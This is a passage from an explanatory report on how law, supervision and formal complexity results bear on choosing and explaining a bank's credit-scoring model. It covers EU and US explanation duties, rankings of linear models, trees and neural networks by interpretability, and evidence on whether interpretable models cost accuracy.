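The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For a linear model, this takes one division. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose weighted sum is above 2.0, and an applicant's sum is 2.6. If each percentage point of credit utilisation adds 0.03, she would have passed with utilisation (2.6 − 2.0)/0.03 = 20 points lower. With a boosted ensemble, the bank can lower her utilisation one point at a time and rerun the model until the outcome changes. The bank can check either answer by running the model once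 more, so this part of the explanation gives it little reason to prefer one type of model over the other.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that considers the information secret must show it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot make refusing access the general rule. The company's concern does have some basis. Chen and Storchan (2021), in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, cite research in which people reconstructed parts of a model from its explanations. They also mention that applicants for Chase credit cards worked out one of the bank's unpublished rules by comparing decisions.

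### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. Article 13 requires the organisation that develops such a system (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it (deployers) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that include, where applicable, information about the system's ability to help explain its output. The article sets no measure of sufficient transparency and mentions no type of model.

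Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people who are significantly and adversely affected by a high-risk system's output the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that this right also covers decisions with a human in the loop, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. A bank may therefore have to explain a loan decision even when a loan officer has the final word.

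*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Credit assessment is in the earlier group (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

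The amendment did not change Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the current text, in which the general date of application is still 2 August 2026 and no exception covers Article 86. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation is already in force. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore arguable whether an applicant refused in December 2026 has the right. If the literal reading is correct, a bank that bought its model could have to give explanations sixteen months before the vendor has to supply the information behind them.

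If the bank puts its credit model into service before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will cover the model only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that retrains its model every few months would have to decide whether retraining with new factors counts as a significant change.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Regulation B requires less than the Court of Justice does, but its official commentary is more exact. The lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal, which is roughly the main-features level applied to one decision. For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways of finding those reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

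The choice can change the letter. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for her debt ratio and 12 for her length of employment:

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 10 | 25 | 15 | 18 | 8 |
| Length of employment | 12 | 20 | 8 | 26 | 14 |

Her main problem is debt if she is compared with people who only just passed, but short employment if she is compared with everyone. A letter giving either reason would be acceptable, so the law has the same ambiguity as the lender's draft of E1, and the bank has to resolve it by choosing a comparison group.

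Both methods assume that each factor earns a separate number of points, as it does in a scorecard or another additive model. This is the closest the American rules come to favouring a family of algorithms. But the commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results, so a lender with a neural network can try to show that its own method qualifies.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific, principal reasons for denying credit. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty remains because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. A 2023 circular dealt with the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's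 *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) reported that ticking a box is enough only if the reason is specific and is a principal one.

American and European applicants may therefore need different kinds of explanation. Chen and Storchan, who worked at JPMorgan, distinguish "If the applicant doesn't have enough income, then she won't get the loan" from "If the applicant increases her income, then she would get the loan". They associate SHAP and LIME with the first kind and counterfactual methods with the second. Regulation B requires something like the first, while the Court of Justice suggested something like the second. For a bank that lends in both places, a list of factors could meet the American requirement but give European customers less than they are entitled to.

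American supervisors also check how banks manage their models in general. The guidance that Chen and Storchan discussed dated from 2011, before the boom in deep learning. New guidance replaced it in April 2026 and applies mainly to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, according to iason's *FED Revised Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

### The European Central Bank's guide

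The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its guide to internal models covers the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. The guide would apply to the lender's credit model only if the lender also used the model for that purpose. The ECB (2025) revised the guide in July 2025 to clarify the use of machine learning. According to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), the machine-learning expectations remained after another update in June 2026.

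The guide describes machine learning by its characteristics, such as a large number of parameters, highly non-linear functions and a need for a lot of data. It does not prohibit such models. According to the detailed summary in iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), a bank that uses one should do the following, among other things:

- justify any added complexity by the improvement in performance, and give an economic rationale for the model's structure and inputs;
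- where complex relationships make the model harder to explain, use explanation tools to measure what each risk driver contributes, both globally and locally;
- document the limitations of those tools and their relevance to different stakeholders, and review at least once a year whether they are adequate;
- record everything needed to reproduce the model, including random seeds and, where relevant, the order of the training data;
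- treat the initial move from a mainly traditional approach to a mainly machine-learning one as a material change.

Highly complex models also need a detailed review in the annual audit plan. These requirements make a boosted ensemble more expensive to run than a logistic regression, and a bank could reasonably make the business decision that a small gain in accuracy is not worth the extra work. The ECB expects a bank to weigh complexity against performance, but the summary does not specify how much better a model must perform to justify added complexity.

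Some researchers read supervisors' demands much more strictly. *SHARC* (2026) describes a "regulatory barrier" to Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts from a new case's similarity to past data. It argues that supervisors in Europe and the United States require risk estimates that a non-technical person can break down into their drivers, and that traditional models allow this by construction. One of its examples is historical simulation, which applies past market movements to today's portfolio to estimate the size of a bad loss. But historical simulation, like Gaussian process regression, has no fitted formula, and statisticians usually call it non-parametric, the label that *SHARC* applies to the excluded method. Supervisors may accept historical simulation more because they have long been familiar with it than because of its form.

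*SHARC* mostly concerns banks' own assessments of their capital needs and American stress tests, which have their own rules. Even there, the ECB does not bar machine-learning models. According to iason's summary, it requires their outputs under stress scenarios to be explainable, plausible and not overly optimistic. A bank can try to demonstrate all three with a Gaussian process.

### Standards with levels

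IEEE 7001, published in 2021 by the engineers' association IEEE, is an attempt at a transparency standard for autonomous systems that is easier to check. It has separate scales for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, each running from 0 (no transparency) to 5. A team can therefore aim for level 3 for one audience and level 1 for another.

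For users, level 1 is mainly documentation and level 2 adds interactive training. Level 3 requires a function the user can activate to get a brief and immediate explanation of what the system has just done. At level 4 the user can also ask what the system would do if something were different. At level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user's needs.

The bank could test level 3 with its loan officers as the users. The numbers below are the bank's to choose, because "brief" and "immediate" have no fixed values:

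1. A tester submits 50 past applications in random order and presses a "why?" button after each score.
2. The explanation must appear within two seconds and contain no more than 60 words.
3. It must concern the latest application. To check this, the tester includes pairs of applicants with similar names and different problems.
4. The system passes if all 50 explanations meet these conditions.

A neural network with a SHAP display could pass this test. A decision tree printed on a card would fail because it has no function for the officer to activate, even though she could trace the decision herself. The level describes what the system does for its user, whatever the form of the model. Like the test for E1, this test would need a separate fidelity requirement.

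ISO/IEC TS 6254, the 2025 technical specification on explainability that provided the earlier umbrella definition, is less suited to a pass-or-fail test. It describes explanation methods and gives guidance on which ones suit which stakeholders' objectives at each stage of a system's life. The bank could use it to list methods to try for E1, but would still need to write the acceptance criterion itself.

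Both standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or company policy requires them. The ICO's guidance, which includes the table that rates neural networks very low, is official advice on complying with UK data-protection law. It is not a statutory code of practice, which British courts would have to take into account where relevant. A British lender that uses a neural network doesn't break the law by disregarding the table. The Fraunhofer catalogue, which includes the list of interpretable models, comes from a research institute and has no legal force of its own.

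### Turning legal wording into a decision

None of these laws, rulings or supervisory texts requires lenders to use a particular algorithm family or forbids them to use one. A compliance officer who excludes neural networks "because of the GDPR" or "because of the ECB" is making a choice that neither requires. That choice may be sensible, for instance if nobody at the bank can validate explanation tools, but she should record it as the bank's choice rather than a legal constraint.

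The wording leaves the bank with several decisions:

| Legal or supervisory demand | What the bank still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Regulation B: the principal reasons | How many reasons to give, and with whom to compare the applicant |
| Court of Justice: which data the company used, and how | How much detail an applicant can follow, and which changes in her data to mention |
| AI Act, Article 13: enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output | What loan officers must be able to do with a score |
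| AI Act, Article 86: clear and meaningful explanations | Who judges whether an explanation is clear, and by what test |
| ECB guide: complexity justified by performance | How large an improvement is worth how much complexity |

Lawyers need to take part in these decisions, because a data scientist cannot determine what "principal" means by looking at a model. The engineers at Daimler Truck struggled with regulatory terms when no legal expert was present. Data scientists are needed too, because a lawyer cannot tell from reading the letter whether its list of factors is accurate.

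For applicants in both jurisdictions, the bank could extend E1 so that the letter lists three factors, measured against people who only just passed, and one change that would have led to approval. To check the stated changes, the bank could take 200 past refusals, apply the change in each letter and rerun the model. All 200 outcomes should switch to approval. This would catch rounding errors and letters generated from an outdated version of the model, and the bank could use the same test for a logistic regression, a boosted ensemble or a neural network.

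## Mathematical comparisons of linear models, trees and neural networks

The law does not require the bank to use a particular model family, and the published rating tables disagree with one another. Some computer scientists have tried to settle which family is more interpretable by defining interpretability mathematically, so that they can calculate or prove the answer. Most of their results rank neural networks as less interpretable than linear models and trees, as the tables usually do. Whether linear models or trees rank higher depends on what someone wants to know about the model.

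### Counting parameters

The simplest way to compare models is by size. In a later version of the 2022 paper on fair trees, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, propose a measure called decision complexity. They define it as the minimum number of parameters that a trained model needs to make a prediction, and count them differently for each family:

- For a tree, they count the nodes, meaning the questions and the leaves. For a random forest, they add up the nodes of all its trees.
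- For a linear or logistic regression, they count the features, and possibly one constant.
- For nearest neighbours, they count the training records.
- For a neural network, they count the connections between units.

A full tree ten questions deep has 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 nodes. A network with four inputs, three hidden units and one output has 4 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 15 connections, which equals the number of nodes in a full tree three questions deep. By this measure, the small network is far simpler than the large tree, which reverses the usual ranking.

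This can also happen with real data. Jo and colleagues trained standard models on three public datasets: COMPAS (criminal reoffending, 6,172 records), Adult (incomes, 30,162 records) and German (credit, 1,000 records).

| Model | COMPAS | Adult | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Full tree, three questions deep | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Tree with at least three records per leaf | 779 | 5,101 | 329 |
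| Neural network with 100 hidden units | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4,629 | 22,621 | 750 |
| Random forest of 100 trees | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 |

The larger tree has a higher count than the network on COMPAS and Adult but a lower one on German. The network's count depends only on the number of features, while a tree can keep growing as it gets more records. A bank that records 20 features for each loan might therefore get the usual ranking, with the tree's count lower than the network's, from 1,000 past loans and the opposite ranking from 30,000.

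The counting rule for trees doesn't quite fit the definition, though, because a single prediction follows one path. The ten-question tree has 2,047 nodes, but each prediction uses only 11 of them, ten questions and a leaf. The small network uses all 15 of its connections every time, so on a literal reading of the definition, the tree has the lower count. The tree's two counts, 11 and 2,047, match Lipton's distinction between the work needed for one prediction and the size of the whole model.

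The parameters also differ in kind, and answering a yes-or-no question is easier than multiplying by 0.37. Jo and colleagues say their measure covers only part of simulatability, which they rated separately, by judgement. They rated the larger trees medium and the networks low, even where the networks had the lower count.

### Comparing families by the questions a computer can answer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, ignore how a model looks and consider how much work a computer must do to answer questions about it. They simplify the setting so that every input is yes or no and the output is one of two classes, such as approve or refuse. For a loan applicant, their four questions are:

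- *Minimum change required.* Could the decision change if at most *k* of her inputs were different?
- *Minimum sufficient reason.* Does the decision have a sufficient reason with at most *k* inputs? A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the model's output whatever the other inputs are.
- *Check sufficient reason.* Is this particular set of her input values a sufficient reason?
- *Count completions.* If only some of her inputs are known, how many of the ways to fill in the rest lead to approval?

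For a given question, one family of models is strictly more interpretable than another if answering the question is a strictly easier type of problem for that family. Complexity theory defines these types. A problem is in *polynomial time* if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model and input, such as the square. For an *NP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the model's size. For a *coNP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can be slow. *#P-complete* problems involve counting solutions, and theorists believe they are harder again. Nobody has proved that these types differ, so all the rankings below rest on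 assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

### A linear loan model

Suppose the bank gives an applicant 3 points for a regular income, 3 for having no past defaults, 1 for a long tenancy and 1 for savings, and approves anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant with all four has 8 points. Her approval has three sufficient reasons from which nothing can be dropped:

- income and no defaults (3 + 3 = 6 points);
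- income, tenancy and savings (3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points);
- no defaults, tenancy and savings (3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points).

All three are *irreducible* because if any item is removed, the rest no longer guarantee approval. The first is the *smallest*. A computer can find it by ranking her inputs by points and adding them from the top until the total reaches 5. This works for any linear model because each input contributes the same number of points regardless of the others.

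The ranking also gives the minimum change that would reverse the decision, which is two inputs. Without the income she would have 5 points and still get the loan, but with a default as well she would have 2 and be turned down.

Counting how many combinations of unknown inputs lead to approval can be hard. If the bank knows only that an applicant has an income, there are eight ways to fill in the other three inputs. The four with no defaults all lead to approval. Of the four with a default, only the one with both tenancy and savings reaches the 5 points needed, so five of the eight lead to approval. With 40 unknown inputs there would be more than a trillion combinations, and no known fast method of counting works for every set of weights.

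A scorecard with small whole-number points is an exception because the computer can keep a table of how many combinations give each total and update it one factor at a time. The work then depends on the highest possible total, not on the number of combinations. Barceló and colleagues also prove that a computer can approximate the count efficiently for any linear model, but not for every neural network.

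### A tree with a redundant test

Now suppose the bank uses a decision tree:

1. Does the applicant have savings? If yes, go to question 2. If no, go to question 3.
2. Does she have a regular income? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.
3. Does she have a regular income? If yes, go to question 4. If no, refuse.
4. Has she ever defaulted? If no, approve. If yes, refuse.

In a bank's decision tree, an applicant with no savings and no income follows the path "no savings, no income" to a refusal. But without an income she would be refused even if she had savings, so the savings test is redundant for her. If the bank copied the path into her refusal letter, she might spend a year saving, apply again and be refused again.

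Software can remove such tests by dropping one condition at a time and checking whether any approval leaf fits the remaining conditions. If it drops "no savings", no approval leaf fits, because both approval leaves require an income, so that condition can be left out. If it also drops "no income", an approval leaf fits, so that condition has to stay, and the letter should mention only her income. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives polynomial-time algorithms for this and reports that they take negligible time in practice.

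The bank could fix this tree by asking about income first, but Izza and colleagues prove that reordering doesn't always help. Suppose the policy is to refuse anyone who has at least one of ten warning signs. Whatever order the tree uses, an applicant who has only the last sign tested goes through all ten tests, although that sign alone is a sufficient reason for refusing her.

Redundant tests are also common in published trees, including those from algorithms that search for the smallest accurate tree. Izza and colleagues examined examples of such trees and found that between 55% and 75% of the paths contained at least one redundant test. One path in a tree about tic-tac-toe positions had five tests, but the contents of two squares were enough to determine the prediction. On some more complex datasets, redundant features outnumbered the needed ones by more than seven to one.

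*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey, uses results like these to call the interpretability of trees a misconception. That seems too strong. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) makes the same case against using paths as explanations but acknowledges that a redundant path is correct but longer than necessary. The extra question takes a loan officer a few seconds to read, but it does harm when someone reads the path as a list of things to change.

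### Why neither linear models nor trees come first

The table gives the results of Barceló and colleagues. Their proofs for trees also cover a slightly more general type of diagram, in which branches can rejoin.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
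| Check sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks, and three are easier for linear models than for networks. The questions are harder for networks because networks can imitate any logical circuit. For inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, *x₁* + *x₂* − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it acts as an "and". A unit that computes max(0, 1 − *x*) acts as a "not". Units like these can encode any logic puzzle, so a fast method for answering the questions for every network would also solve every logic puzzle quickly.

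The smallest sufficient reason for a decision is easier to compute for a linear model than for a tree. In a tree, the importance of one input depends on the others. In the loan tree, for example, savings matter only for applicants who have an income and a past default. The inputs therefore have no fixed ranking for a computer to work down, and in the worst case it has to try a huge number of combinations.

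It is easier to count the kinds of applicant a tree approves than the kinds a linear model approves, because a tree's leaves divide applicants into groups that don't overlap. The loan tree uses three yes-or-no inputs, so there are eight kinds of applicant. The leaf for applicants with savings and an income covers two of them, and the leaf for applicants with an income but no savings or defaults covers one, so the tree approves three kinds.

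Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the belief that shallow networks are easier to explain than deep ones. If the weights have few digits and a further unproved assumption holds, finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The theorem depends on a gap that wide, so it does not show that networks with 6 layers are easier to explain than networks with 7.

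### Easy for a computer

Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that most definitions depend on human judgement. Their measure differs from human understanding in ways that matter for the bank.

Complexity theory measures computational work relative to the size of the model, so a tree with a million leaves and a linear model with 5,000 weights belong to the same easy class as a tree that fits on a card. Software could trim a path through the huge tree almost instantly, but an auditor couldn't read the whole tree.

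The results also describe the worst case as models grow. A network with four yes-or-no inputs has only 2⁴ = 16 possible applicants, so a computer can run it on all of them and answer every question in the table from the outputs. The 15-connection network is therefore easy to explain in this sense, although the same questions can be hard to answer for larger neural networks. A theorem about neural networks gives the bank a reason to expect difficulty with large ones, but it doesn't prove that a particular network will be hard to explain.

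### Explaining the interpretable models

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, call a model comprehensible if a person can find an irreducible sufficient reason for a prediction by inspecting the model without a computer. They argue that trees and rule lists fail this test, so even these models need explaining.

Rule lists show the problem better than trees. Suppose the bank uses three rules in order:

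1. If the applicant has an income and no defaults, approve.
2. If she has no savings, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

An applicant with no income, no defaults and no savings does not meet the first rule and is refused under the second. A correct reason for the refusal is "no savings and no income". "No savings" is not sufficient by itself, because an applicant with no savings would get the loan if she had an income and no defaults. Copying the rule that applied can therefore give a wrong reason, whereas copying the path through a tree gives a correct reason that may be longer than necessary.

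Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also prove that deciding whether any change to the input could alter a rule list's prediction is NP-complete. A person can do this for a list of three rules, but no known method is always fast for long lists.

Their test is demanding, because someone who finds a correct reason with one unnecessary item has arguably understood the decision well enough for most purposes. The researchers judged from examples that an average decision-maker wouldn't see the shorter reasons, but they didn't test any decision-makers. They still see a case for using these models, because software can explain them efficiently. In their experiments with trees and rule lists on a laptop, no run reached the 30-minute limit, even though finding an irreducible reason for a rule list is hard in theory. Worst-case results can therefore understate what the bank's software could do.

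Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, looked for the features of a model that cause the difficulty. They treat a quantity such as the number of rules as a separate parameter *k* and look for methods whose running time is *f(k)* × *nᶜ*, where *n* is the size of the input and *c* is a constant. The factor *f(k)* may grow explosively, but this does little harm if *k* stays small. They found that:

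- A computer can find an irreducible reason for a single tree in polynomial time, however large the tree is.
- For a rule list or an unordered set of rules, the problem is hard even if every rule has only a few conditions. It becomes manageable if the number of rules is small.
- For an ensemble of trees that vote, it is manageable if there are few trees and each is small. Many tiny trees are enough to make it hard, and a few large ones probably are too.

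This helps with design decisions like those at REHAU, where process engineers wanted at most 15 to 20 rules with simple conditions. Only the limit on the number of rules makes reasons tractable to compute. REHAU's planned system combined the predictions of several rules, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. The results also separate rules from trees, which most rating tables group together. Ordyniak and colleagues advise practitioners that rule sets may look simple but can be harder to explain than trees.

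### One applicant or every applicant

The questions so far concern one decision, which suits E1, the requirement for refused applicants. The auditors in E3 want to know how the model treats everyone. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a *global sufficient reason* as a set of features whose values determine the model's output for every possible applicant. If such a set excludes postcode, postcode never affects a decision once the other features are known.

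Unlike one applicant's decision, which can have a huge number of irreducible reasons, a whole model has exactly one irreducible global reason. It consists of the features that make a difference to at least one applicant. This changes which family is easier to explain:

| Finding the smallest sufficient reason | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one applicant | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
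| For all applicants | coNP-complete | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

Linear models are the easiest to explain for a single applicant, and trees are the easiest to explain as a whole. For explanations that cover all applicants, linear models are in the same complexity class as neural networks. This is surprising because anyone can read a linear model's weights, but a weight does not show whether a feature ever changes a decision. Suppose a bank gives 3 points for income, 3 for a record without defaults and 1 for savings, and approves applicants with at least 6 points. Without savings, the possible totals are 0, 3 and 6. Savings raise these to 1, 4 and 7, which never changes a decision.

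To find out whether postcode ever decides an application under a linear model, a computer has to check whether any combination of the other features gives a total just below the threshold. This can be hard when there are many arbitrary weights. For a scorecard with small whole-number points, the table of totals solves this problem too. With a tree, the computer can compare each approval leaf with each refusal leaf. If any pair conflicts only over postcode, postcode decides somebody's application. A tree with 50 leaves has at most 25 × 25 = 625 pairs to compare.

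The results concern only approvals and refusals. If the bank also uses the score to set interest rates, a single point for savings could cost an applicant money even though it never affects whether she gets a loan.

For linear models, trees and neural networks alike, it is easy to check whether a feature is necessary for a particular decision. Bassan and colleagues call a feature *necessary* if every sufficient reason for the decision contains it, and prove that this is so exactly when changing that feature alone can reverse the decision. With yes-or-no inputs, a computer can change each one in turn and rerun the model. In the first linear example, no input appears in all three reasons, and the applicant's loan would still be approved if any single input changed.

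### Reasons that are nearly sufficient

A sufficient reason must guarantee the outcome whatever the other inputs are, so it can be very long. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give the extreme example of a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs. A yes on the first input is worth 1,000 points, a yes on any other is worth 1, and the threshold is 1,250. For someone with a yes on every input, a sufficient reason must include the first input and at least 250 others. But if each unknown input is equally likely to be yes or no, the first input alone leads to the same outcome with a probability of at least 0.999999.

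They therefore study reasons that hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In the first loan model, an income alone leads to approval in five of eight cases, so it is a 62.5% reason. A computer can efficiently find the smallest such reason for a linear model if a small tolerance around the chosen probability is allowed. For trees, it is hard even to find a reason close to the smallest size. This gives linear models another advantage in explaining a decision about one applicant, but the result depends on treating each unknown input as the toss of a fair coin, whereas real applicants with savings are more likely than others to have an income.

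In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) replace the coin tosses with a fixed dataset, such as the bank's past applications. They prove that an algorithm can then find an irreducible, nearly sufficient reason for the whole model in polynomial time, whatever the model family. The algorithm starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one that matters least, stopping when another removal would push the average probability below the target.

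This works because knowing one more feature never lowers the average over all applicants, though it can lower the figure for a single applicant. Suppose an applicant in the first loan model has an income, no defaults and a long tenancy, but no savings. Her income alone is a 62.5% reason for approval. Adding her lack of savings leaves four possible combinations, of which only two lead to approval, so the figure falls to 50%. Finding reasons of this kind for one applicant remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

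For the auditors, the 2026 result weakens the case for excluding neural networks, because one kind of global explanation can now be computed efficiently for every model family. But if no two past applicants had exactly the same income, each applicant matches only herself, and income alone counts as a 100% reason for every decision. The bank would have to group incomes into bands before the explanation meant much.

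A strict sufficient reason must hold even for impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Relying on real applications at least avoids such cases. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) prove in *Hard to Explain* that when a second model filters out unrealistic inputs, the difficulty of explaining that second model dominates. If the bank pairs a simple tree with a neural network that recognises realistic applicants, finding an irreducible reason can become NP-hard, even though it is easy for the tree alone.

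### Results that could serve as acceptance criteria

The ranking of families can't serve as an acceptance criterion. If the bank required a model from a family that is easy in theory, it would admit the tree with a million leaves and exclude the network with 15 connections. Several of the properties behind the ranking, however, are ones that the bank can test on a fitted model:

- *Size.* A tree may have at most 15 nodes, or a regression at most 12 non-zero weights. Anyone can check this by counting. Separate limits for each family are safer than one limit on decision complexity, because a node and a connection take different amounts of effort to follow.
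- *Irreducible reasons.* For each of 200 past refusals, software must prove within one minute that the factors in the letter are a sufficient reason and that none of them is redundant. A tree or a linear model should pass this test for speed easily. A small network might also pass, and a large one might run out of time.
- *Single changes.* The letter must name every factor that would have reversed the refusal on its own. With yes-or-no factors, this is quick to check for any family.
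- *No effect of postcode.* Software must prove that changing the postcode alone never changes a decision. This is practical for a tree of moderate size or a points-based scorecard. For a neural network, the bank would need a verification tool, which may not finish.

The second criterion could conflict with E1, which allows only three factors per letter. A sufficient reason may need more than three, and Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a classic psychology paper for the view that more than nine is probably too many for people. The bank could instead require the model to refuse at least 95% of the past applicants who share the three factors in the letter. Finding the best three may be hard, but the bank can check a given three for any kind of model by counting how many of those applicants it refuses. The bank should also set a minimum number of matching applicants, so that a letter can't pass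 just because its three factors describe nobody else.

The postcode criterion is stricter than E3, which requires only a report that lets auditors detect an effect. Like E3, it would miss variables that stand in for postcode. None of the four criteria replaces E1's fifty-reader test.

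## Benchmark evidence on the accuracy cost of an interpretable model

A limit such as "at most 12 non-zero weights" is easy to check, but it could make the bank's credit model worse at predicting who will repay. If the bank makes interpretability mandatory, it has to accept any loss of accuracy, however large, so it helps to know the likely size beforehand.

### A curve drawn without data

Presentations on explainable AI often include a chart with accuracy on one axis and interpretability on the other. Families of algorithms lie along a single falling curve, with neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees or linear models at the interpretable end. DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a well-known version in August 2016 when it invited proposals for its explainable AI programme.

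Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that this chart is not based on data and its axes have no units. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

A chart of the trade-off would need more than one point per model family, even if it used real data, because models from the same family can differ greatly in both accuracy and readability. OVGU's *Research paper published in IJIM* reports that researchers who studied users' ratings also object to drawing the trade-off as continuous.

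### Rudin's case

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a debt ratio or a number of late payments. After preprocessing, she argues, logistic regression and rule lists often do about as well on such data as boosted trees, random forests and neural networks. She gives several examples:

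- *Power failures in New York.* On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models were sparse ones.
- *Criminal reoffending.* COMPAS, a commercial risk score, uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.
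- *Credit default.* A 2018 competition run by FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and an additive model won a prize.

These cases show that an interpretable model can lose almost no accuracy, but not how often this happens, since most of them come from Rudin's own work. The COMPAS comparison is also weaker evidence because experts designed that score by hand, so matching it doesn't mean matching the best machine-learning model.

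Rudin also points out that models with more inputs are more exposed to data-entry errors, which benchmarks usually miss. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A model with many inputs may therefore lose some of its accuracy advantage in practice.

### Many models that are nearly as good

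Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. The *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains every model that is almost as accurate as the best one. If *F* is the collection of models under consideration, *e₀* is the lowest error and *ε* is the tolerated loss, then the set is

*R = { f in F : error(f) ≤ e₀ + ε }*

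If a bank's best model is wrong about 12% of applicants and the bank tolerates one more percentage point of error, the set of acceptable models includes every model that is wrong about 13% or fewer. Rudin argues that when this set is large and its models make varied predictions, it probably contains a simple model.

Loan repayment looks like a favourable case for interpretable models. Whether someone repays depends partly on later events, such as losing a job, that no application form can record. This limits the accuracy of every model, and many different models may come close to the limit.

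The bank can look for signs of a large set without calculating its size. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that when the set was large, most standard methods performed similarly and accurate sparse models existed. It therefore recommends running the standard methods first, because they are easier to train than constrained models. If their scores are similar, a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measured the share of good models among trees and linear models on 19 datasets, and found that this share fell as the models became more complex. But even if a large share of simple models are good, the best of them may be worse than the best complex one.

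The argument fails when the outcome depends on a combination of inputs that simple models can't express. Suppose a machine breaks down whenever an odd number of its ten switches are on, and all combinations are equally common. A decision tree that checks only nine switches is right half the time, because the tenth can always reverse the answer. A tree that checks all ten needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, so no small tree is in the Rashomon set. But if an engineer adds a feature for whether the number of switches on is odd, a tree can predict the outcome by checking that feature alone.

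In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) object that Rudin gives no rigorous argument that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. They add that a decision tree in the set may be too big to read, and that a readable model may take too long to find, because finding an optimal tree is NP-hard. How much the search time matters depends on the data. Rudin reports that the algorithm behind the three-rule list for Florida found the best possible list in under a minute.

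### Comparisons on tabular data

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven commonly used models on twenty tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, like the bank's loan records). Across 68,500 runs, they found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This is good evidence against the belief that only black boxes can be accurate, but it doesn't show that interpretable models are as accurate on every dataset. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when combinations of many features determine the outcome, although they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

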